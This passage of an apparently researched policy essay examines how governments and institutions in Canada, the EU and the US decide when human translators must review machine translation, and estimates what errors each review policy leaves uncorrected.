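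Nobody could review everything the machines produce, but Canada could feasibly check a sample. One percent of GCtranslate's output is 3.8 million words, or about 5,600 for each of 683 translators, which is perhaps a day's reading per year. This would not protect a person who receives a bad letter, but it would give the government an error rate, which the total of 380 million words does not. Elizabeth Marshman, a translation scholar at the University of Ottawa, made a similar point to Capital Current, saying that impressive page counts guarantee nothing without skilled people to monitor the output.

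One per cent of eTranslation's output would be 8.9 million pages, more than three times what the Commission's department produces in a year. Most of that text belongs to other organisations, and eTranslation is used in many places without access to staff who know its weaknesses. A Portuguese town hall that uses it to read a Latvian certificate, for example, cannot ask the Commission's Latvian translators to check the translation.

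Rebuilding a translation team takes years, as the Commission found with Irish. From 2015 it had a timetable for translating much more legislation into Irish and money for the posts, but it went from 11 Irish translators that year to only 21 at the end of 2018, when it had planned for at least 25. A recruitment competition in 2018 drew 190 expressions of interest, but only 91 people qualified to sit the tests. Machine translation did not cause this shortage, but the shortage suggests what an institution would face if it let its Estonian or Maltese team run down and then decided to rebuild it.

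Machine translation also depends on human translators. eTranslation learns from Euramis, an archive of translations by the EU institutions. Ellinides (2026) reports in *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI* that the archive holds 2 billion sentences and grows by 400,000 a day. As head of the department, he plans to use it for the EU's own language model, based on one by the French company Mistral. Canada likewise trained GCtranslate on the bureau's past translations, intends to retrain it on material selected by professionals, and relies on translators to assess its output. If translators increasingly correct machine drafts instead of starting from the original, the mistakes they overlook will enter the archive, and the next system may learn to repeat them.

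### What the institutions say they gain

Translation services defend the machines on two grounds: they free translators for difficult texts, and they give people translations that would otherwise not exist.

The claim about difficult texts is reasonable for individual tasks. Markus Foti, a veteran translator who runs the Commission's machine translation division, told Politico that he used to walk to a library to find a paragraph and retype it, and that he can now spend that time translating. Canada's procurement department says that GCtranslate handles routine business documents so that professionals can concentrate on "complex, high-value government content".

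If this were happening on a large scale at the Commission, legislation should make up a growing share of the translators' work. Its share was almost unchanged, at 56% in 2024 and 57% in the breakdown on the Commission's website in October 2026. External communication and web content fell from 19% to 15%, a drop of about 70,000 pages. That would fit the decision to translate some press releases by machine with no human oversight, described in Politico Europe's *EU gives more power to AI translation machines* (2023). But 2024 was also an election year with more than usual to announce, which could also explain the drop. The Canadian word counts do not separate hard texts from easy ones, so they cannot settle the question either.

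The case for wider access is stronger. A press release that used to appear in a few languages can now appear in all of them, and journalists who work in Latvian need not wait. Slator's *The European Commission Launches a Free Web Translation Plugin* cites research for the Commission in six countries, where English was often the main alternative to the local language online, although only 40% of EU residents reported strong English. Without machine translation, most of these readers would get English or nothing, rather than a professional translation. In Yiazou's (2025) interview, *New Digital Europe Programme tools are designed to break language barriers*, Ellinides also named universities, small firms and charities among those who benefit. Few of them could pay for translation into 24 languages.

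In Canada, wider access to machine translation may help French, the smaller language, because French speakers can write in French and let colleagues read a machine translation instead of having to work in English. The federal Commissioner of Official Languages, Raymond Théberge, welcomed GCtranslate as an aid to translation and language learning, but warned that tools trained largely on English can treat French unequally.

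Hersberger's objection concerns the public rather than the staff. In a hypothetical example, someone who reads a machine-translated explanation of a tax credit may wrongly conclude that they do not qualify. French speakers would bear most of that risk because most translation goes from English into French, so they read the software's version while English speakers read the tax office's original text.

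The Commission's newer tools also draft text. eBriefing drafts a briefing from up to ten documents in any language. eReply analyses an incoming request, such as a report that a country has broken EU law, and drafts the answer. An official who uses eTranslation to read a Hungarian complaint has a translation that a Hungarian speaker could compare with the original. eBriefing may instead give her a page of English that merges a sentence from the complaint with material from nine other documents. To check that sentence, a colleague would first have to identify it.

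## Rules on when a person must check the translation

An institution that machine-translates hundreds of millions of words a year cannot have people read them all, so someone has to decide which translations need human review. Canada's government sorts texts by how much harm an error could do. The European Ombudsman publishes most machine translations unchecked, with a warning, and tells readers which version to trust. American health regulators require a qualified translator for certain kinds of text.

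### Canada's line between routine and high-impact text

The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* (page dated 21 May 2026) makes GCtranslate the default tool for routine internal translation once a department has access to it. For high-impact translations, such as those for ministers or the public, the department must have a professional translator review the output, either at the Translation Bureau or in its own equivalent team. The government also "strongly" recommends reviewing GCtranslate's output in general, to keep English and French equal in quality, but does not specify who should do it.

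Those two examples are the notice's only definition of "high-impact". The Translation Bureau gives employees more help in *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*. They should ask a professional to review the translation or translate the whole text if an error could harm someone's reputation, misinform people, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate language rights. Slides titled *Translation Bureau's GCtranslate* add examples. Errors in laws, Cabinet submissions, contracts and anything for public release can cause serious harm. Informal emails, Teams messages, personal notes and minutes of internal meetings are suitable for machine translation.

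The questions and the examples can lead to opposite decisions. For example, managers at a national park might agree in an internal meeting to close a bridge to vehicles over three tonnes, and the French minutes might give the limit as thirteen. An employee who used the list of examples would conclude that minutes don't need checking, but one who asked the five questions would send them to a translator.

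Individual agencies may also describe the duty more weakly than the notice does. In *Discover GCtranslate*, a message to Parks Canada staff, Rawan El-Komos "strongly recommended" consulting the bureau about high-visibility content and texts where errors could affect safety. Employees who had read only her message could reasonably think that review of a public web page was optional. She also told staff that a translator's revision typically takes one business day, which leaves little excuse for skipping it. It is unclear whether the bureau can keep up that pace as dozens more organisations start using the tool.

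Departments have 90 days after getting GCtranslate to confirm that they have implemented the notice. They do not have to report how many high-impact texts they produced or how many of them a translator reviewed. The government plans to reassess the policy within two years, but without those figures it will not know whether departments followed the rule on review.

### The European Ombudsman's warning

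The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has offered almost every document on her website in all 24 official languages since November 2023. When someone first opens a page in a language it hasn't yet been translated into, eTranslation translates it automatically. The office labels the result as machine translation and marks the source version.

People translate the complaint form, the instructions for complaining, the annual report, public consultations and most of the office's own rules. Decisions on complaints are available in English and in the complainant's language, and readers of other languages get raw machine translation. This division is sensible because those readers usually want only the gist. But a mistranslated decision could convince a reader with a similar problem that complaining is pointless.

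The Ombudsman tells visitors that nobody checks these translations, that they may contain errors, and that she accepts no liability for them. She tells those with doubts to consult the source version. A journalist or lawyer can do that, or find someone who can, but most people open the Portuguese page because they cannot read the English one. They also need a reason to doubt the text, and the warning on NHK's subtitles did not give its Chinese viewers one.

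The office also replaces machine translations as eTranslation improves. Readers get better text, but anyone who quoted the old wording in a letter may find it is no longer on the page.

### Required review in American health care

Hospitals, clinics and other health programmes that receive US federal money must follow a stricter rule, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, whose current text is in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR). A qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

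The last condition covers much medical writing. It applies to discharge instructions that name two drugs, though it may not apply to a dental appointment reminder. A hospital that wants to use unedited machine translation has to argue that the text is unimportant, that errors in it are tolerable, and that its language is simple. In Canada, by contrast, an employee can start by assuming that an internal text is routine.

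The rule is still in force, although a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that contains it in October 2025. The court voided those parts only insofar as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and the rest of the regulation remains in force, according to the health department's notice of the decision (Federal Register, 2026). The court did not name the section on translation, which was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026.

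When the department proposed mandatory review, it reported that all the studies it had looked at found error rates too high for use in health settings, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*. Systems have improved since those studies. But even at the 2% rate that Mehandru and colleagues cite for Spanish, a patient who gets thirty sentences has nearly an even chance of getting a harmful one, so the case for review does not depend on the older figures.

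The rule's main weakness is that it does not require review before the patient gets the document. In a letter summarised in McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the department asked for review "as soon as practicable". A hospital could hand over machine-translated instructions on Friday evening and have a translator find a wrong dose on Monday. The letter is more helpful on who may check the translation, since an employee who merely considers herself proficient in the language does not qualify. States add their own disclosure and review requirements, which differ according to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, so a hospital chain may need several procedures.

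### The District of Columbia's website guide

The DC Office of Human Rights' *Machine Translation Software in Agencies' Websites and Mobile Apps* (2023) lets city agencies use automatic translation if they have a good reason and request a waiver through the city's technology office. The Office of Human Rights does not endorse the software but accepts that agencies with few technical resources may have no more efficient option.

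The guidance's most useful advice concerns linked documents. A translation button on a web page usually leaves attached PDFs in English, so a resident may read an introduction in Amharic but be unable to read the linked application form. Agencies should have those documents professionally translated and give each link a title in both languages. Qualified translators should also review the software's output.

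The guide recommends automatic translation for pages that change constantly, which are also the hardest for a reviewer to keep up with. It provides model disclaimers for this use, including a notice that differences created by the translation have no legal effect. An agency could easily add the disclaimer and neglect the review, because adding it takes only a few minutes.

It is unclear whether the guide still applies. It dates from December 2023, and its review requirement relies on federal advice from December 2021. The Justice Department has since removed its language access material from public view, so an agency that follows the guide's reference may not find that advice.

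### American federal guidance since 2025

In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 directing agencies to improve access for people with limited English. That April, the Justice Department rescinded its main guidance on the subject, issued in 2002, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

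The Attorney General's July guidance to all federal agencies, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (Department of Justice, 2025), encourages them to consider offering services only in English where the law allows, and to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money. If a service in another language is critical to an agency's mission, the agency should have the information translated accurately, with a note that English is the authoritative version.

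The memo does not explain what responsible use is, as FedScoop noted, and the government's general rules on AI offered little help with translation either. Advice on a federal website, quoted in beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all*, was much clearer: "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator." An agency could follow both by translating with software and then hiring a reviewer. But the memo mentions the savings and not the reviewer, and a manager with a smaller budget may well leave out the reviewer too. The Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) says the department also suspended lep.gov, its website on limited English proficiency, so agencies lost a source of help just as the department was encouraging them to use the software.

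The Attorney General promised new guidance within 180 days, by January 2026, but it came out on 12 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration directs federal agencies to move to English-only, ditch foreign-language materials* quotes its central instruction, that agencies "should strive to operate solely in English". They must review their multilingual programmes. UA.News' *US Justice Department urged agencies to prioritize English* reports that the guidance calls for ending any programme that is neither required by law nor needed for the agency's work. The public can comment until 11 January 2027, so the wording may change. World Journal's *聯邦機構將獨尊英語 衝擊2700萬人* reports that the government had already closed the Spanish version of its main website, USA.gov, which had existed since 2003.

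Ending official translations removes one source of unchecked machine translation but probably increases the use of another, the browser's translate button. More than 27 million people in the United States have limited English, and many of those who lose an official Spanish page will presumably press that button. Much like the foreign readers of Akazawa's posts, they will then read raw output that the agency did not choose, has not seen and cannot correct.

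The executive order and the July memo apply to federal agencies. They do not cancel the duties of hospitals, states and others that receive federal money, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues. A clinic must have a qualified translator review a machine-translated consent form, but the memo does not require an immigration office to do the same for a hearing notice. Enforcement may also weaken, because the Justice Department no longer relies on regulations that bar practices harming people of a particular national origin even when no discrimination is intended.

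Other parts of the government want more checking. In 2026, the US Commission on Civil Rights unanimously approved a report that listed over-reliance on machine translation among the recurring problems and recommended quality controls, according to the Association of Language Companies' *ALC Applauds Historic U.S. Commission on Civil Rights Report Affirming Language Access*. The association's support is to be expected, since its members sell translation and some of them testified, but the commissioners came from both parties. Their recommendations are not binding. Four members of Congress had introduced a bill in January that would require every federal agency to publish a language access plan.

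### Migration cases under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, puts the strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Among these are systems intended to help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of evidence. A program that translates an asylum seeker's statement may not fall in that class, although one that scored her credibility clearly would.

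Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk to people's rights, for example because it only prepares material for a later assessment. Recital 53, in the explanatory part of the Act, gives AI used "for translation of initial documents" as one example of such a preparatory tool. The reasoning is that a person still makes the assessment, so the tool should have very little effect on it.

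That reasoning works for a tool that sorts files by date, because an official can see the original files, but a caseworker who cannot read Pashto has only the translation. The refusal that Mirkhail described depended on a single pronoun. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not override its articles, and the exemption in Article 6 is unavailable if the system materially influences the outcome of a decision, so the point is arguable. A lawyer could say that a translation has such influence when it is the only version of the applicant's evidence the caseworker can read. An authority could answer that the legislators considered translation and named it as an example of low risk. "Initial documents" is also vague. It might mean a birth certificate attached to the form, or the whole account of why someone fled.

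If a translation system counts as high-risk, Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to stay aware of automation bias, a problem few laws name so directly. But a caseworker who is aware of automation bias still cannot see that "we" should be "I" if they don't read Pashto. Article 26 comes closer to a remedy because it requires the authority to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. For a translation, that ought to mean someone who can read the original, although the Act does not say so.

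None of this yet binds authorities that use such systems. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them for migration and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the duties may not cover free tools on an official's phone, because the classification depends largely on the developer's intended use, and developers of general translation apps do not sell them as asylum software.

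### What each policy leaves uncorrected

A small calculation shows what these choices mean for an office. Assume that it machine-translates 1,000 documents, 100 of which are high-impact, that 2% of all the documents contain one critical error each, and that a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the documents she reads. If N is the number of documents, n the number reviewed, p the error rate and c the share caught, the expected number of errors left is:

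$$E=p\,(N-c\,n)$$

With the 100 high-impact documents reviewed, that gives 0.02 × (1,000 − 80), or 18.4.

| Policy | Reviews needed | Critical errors left | Of these, in high-impact documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Review the high-impact documents | 100 | 18.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, but staff class 31 of them as routine | 69 | 18.9 | 0.9 |
| Two independent reviews of each high-impact document | 200 | 18.1 | 0.1 |
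| Review everything | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4 |

Reviewing every document takes ten times as much work as reviewing only the high-impact ones, and it leaves just as many errors in the high-impact ones. An office with time for 200 reviews can do more for the people affected by high-impact documents by having each of those documents read twice, provided the second reader does not simply trust the first.

The value of selective review depends on how much worse an error is in a high-impact document. It might look like a waste of money to a manager who considers only the fall in total errors, from 20 to 18.4. If the office considers an error in a high-impact document fifty times worse than one elsewhere, the 20 errors amount to 118 units of harm. Reviewing the 100 high-impact documents removes 80 of those units, and reviewing the other 900 documents removes only about 14 more.

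The 18 errors in routine documents are still critical. An office that leaves them uncorrected is assuming that colleagues will notice most of them or that the errors will have little effect. That assumption is reasonable for a meeting invitation but not for the bridge closure in the park.

The assumed rates are plausible, but some are optimistic. Professional post-editors working without highlights corrected at most about 86% of the errors planted by Sarti and colleagues, so 80% is reasonable for a professional with enough time. If a hurried reviewer catches only half, one critical error remains in the high-impact documents instead of 0.4. High-impact documents also probably contain more than their share of errors, because legal language is harder to translate than office email. This strengthens the case for starting with them.

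### Sorting documents and choosing reviewers

The calculation supports sorting documents by consequence, but only if staff sort them correctly. The figure of 31 wrongly classed documents comes from a related policy, the European Commission's 2017 rules on which public consultations to translate and into which languages. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 7/2016/PL on the European Commission's language policy* examined 61 consultations opened in the months after the rules were adopted and found that 19 of them, or 31%, did not follow the policy. Some may have been ready before the rules were adopted, so the rate could have improved later. The rules were also vague. They called for consultations of "broad public interest" to appear in additional languages, but the Commission had not explained what counted as broad interest or how many languages it meant. The term "high-impact" could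 cause the same problem.

A document can also change class after someone has sorted it. For example, an employee machine-translates an internal summary of a new benefit, and a month later a colleague in the press office pastes the French version onto a public page. The employee was right to treat the summary as routine, but the colleague may assume someone has already checked the translation. Labelling it as unchecked machine translation in the file itself would warn the press office.

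Checking a random tenth of the routine documents would catch few errors but would show whether documents are being sorted correctly. If 31 high-impact documents were misclassified as routine, the sample would contain about three of them, and the chance of finding at least one would be about 96%. The office could then look for others of the same kind.

Human review needs a named reviewer who reads both languages and has enough time. The evidence for the language requirement is good, since only visitors with good Spanish avoided being misled in the museum experiment. There is less evidence about time, because no experiment in this field has put professionals under a real deadline. The case for naming the reviewer is practical rather than experimental. Without a name, nobody can say whose procedure to fix, as happened in the Afghan case with the altered pronoun.

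Even when an office names a reviewer, the translation may be poorly checked without anyone noticing. The office may choose someone who took two years of the language at school, or give a good translator so many pages that she can only skim them. The reviewer's initials on the form don't show how long she spent on a document. A manager has some chance of noticing poor reviews if the form also records the time spent and another translator occasionally rereads a sample.

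### Terms, reference versions and forms

A list of fixed terms gives the translation system, or the person checking its output, the required wording for names, offices and legal concepts. NHK could have used such a list for the names of the islands. The best evidence that these lists help comes from *Last Translation Benchmark*, in which systems did far better when their instructions included the relevant rules. Those rules described exactly what each example tested, so an ordinary glossary will help much less.

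A term list does not prevent a reversed negation or a wrong deadline, and it can introduce errors. If the list gives *recours*, a legal challenge, as the French for "appeal", the translation of a police appeal for witnesses may refer to a lawsuit. When an entry is wrong, the software will repeat the mistake in every document, although a consistent mistake is easy to find and replace.

Naming a reference version settles which text counts in a dispute. This is useful between institutions, where both sides have lawyers and translators, and for a Japanese minister's office that wants its English quoted correctly. When the reader is an individual, it mostly protects the issuer. The US memo directs agencies to declare English authoritative in material for people who do not read English well. Suppose an agency's Spanish letter mistakenly allows thirty days for an appeal, and a recipient appeals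 on day twenty, after the deadline in the English version. She followed the only instructions she could understand, but the English deadline applies. An office that declares English authoritative could promise to accept late appeals when its translation caused the delay, which would also give it a reason to have the translation checked.

Warnings without a reference version are even weaker, because readers learn that something may be wrong but not where. Readers who see the same warning on every page will probably stop noticing it. A warning would be more useful if it included a telephone number for someone who speaks the reader's language.

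Pre-translated forms avoid the problem for anything officials say often. A translator and a lawyer can spend a week on a one-page consent form that thousands of people will then read. American judges have praised such forms. Most failures occur when officials don't use the form. The Pennsylvania trooper, for example, had Spanish forms in his car but never took them out. Others occur when the English form changes and nobody updates the translations, or when the person cannot read, like the Brazilian detainee who dictated his asylum papers.

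A translated form also works in only one direction, because someone who reads a well-translated question in Tigrinya will still answer in Tigrinya. In 2023 the British Home Office sent asylum seekers a questionnaire with more than 50 questions, to be completed in English within 20 working days, and suggested online translation tools to those who had difficulty. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, recounts this from a report in The Guardian. If applicants did not return the questionnaire, the Home Office could treat their claims as withdrawn. A proper translation would have helped them understand the questions, but they would still have needed someone to translate their answers. Instead, the government left people who knew little English to produce the evidence in their own cases with software whose output they could not check.

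Wang also searched the web in March 2024 and May 2025 for guidelines on using machine translation and reported a glaring lack of them. The search used only a single English phrase in Google and missed both the District of Columbia's guide and the US health rule. An official who searched the same way would miss them too.

### Reports of errors and the right to an interpreter

Readers who know both languages can catch mistakes that an institution's own staff miss, as users of X did with the translation of Modi's post. Institutions should therefore make bad translations easy to report and have someone who can correct them. The European Ombudsman invites visitors to report problems with manual translations through a contact form. For machine translations, where errors are more likely, the same page gives the warning and advises visitors to read the source.

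Relying on readers to report translation errors works well for a prime minister's post that millions of people can see, but badly for a private letter, whose recipient has nothing to compare it with and may fear that complaining will hurt her case. An office can therefore infer very little from a lack of reports. When someone does report an error, the office should check other documents for the same mistake. If the error is a wrong deadline in a template, for example, correcting one letter would leave everyone else who received the template with the wrong date.

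In live conversation, no one can check a translation before the other person hears it, so the equivalent of human review is an interpreter. American health programmes must offer a qualified interpreter, free of charge, whenever interpretation is required. They may rely on untrained adults or children only as a temporary measure in an emergency, and the interpreter who arrives later must confirm or add to what was said. The child protection manager Rudo did something similar when he used Google Translate while waiting for an interpreter. The same conditions would be reasonable for using an app.

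The evidence for professional interpreters is stronger than for most of these practices, though little of it compares them with software. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* cites findings that access to professional interpreters can reduce readmissions and shorten hospital stays. Wang cites a BBC investigation in which interpreting problems contributed to at least 80 cases of babies in England dying or suffering serious brain injuries between 2018 and 2022. That count covers missing and poor interpreting of all kinds, so it shows how serious the harm can be but not how machine translation performs.

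A doctor used Google Translate to tell the family of two-year-old Awaab Ishak to take him to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. The coroner at the British inquest into his death wrote that the family should have had clear instructions through "an appropriate translator". The inquest attributed the death to mould in the family's flat, not to the translation, but the instruction was as important as any the family received.

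A right to an interpreter does little good if none is available, as British nurses and social workers described, or if the person does not know about the right. American patients may also decline an interpreter. If a patient wants a relative to interpret instead, the health rule requires her to say so in private, with a qualified interpreter present, so that the relative cannot speak for her. The rule has no similar safeguard for a patient who declines all language help. If a receptionist uses an app to ask whether she wants an interpreter, the app could mistranslate the exchange and lead the receptionist to record a refusal she never gave.
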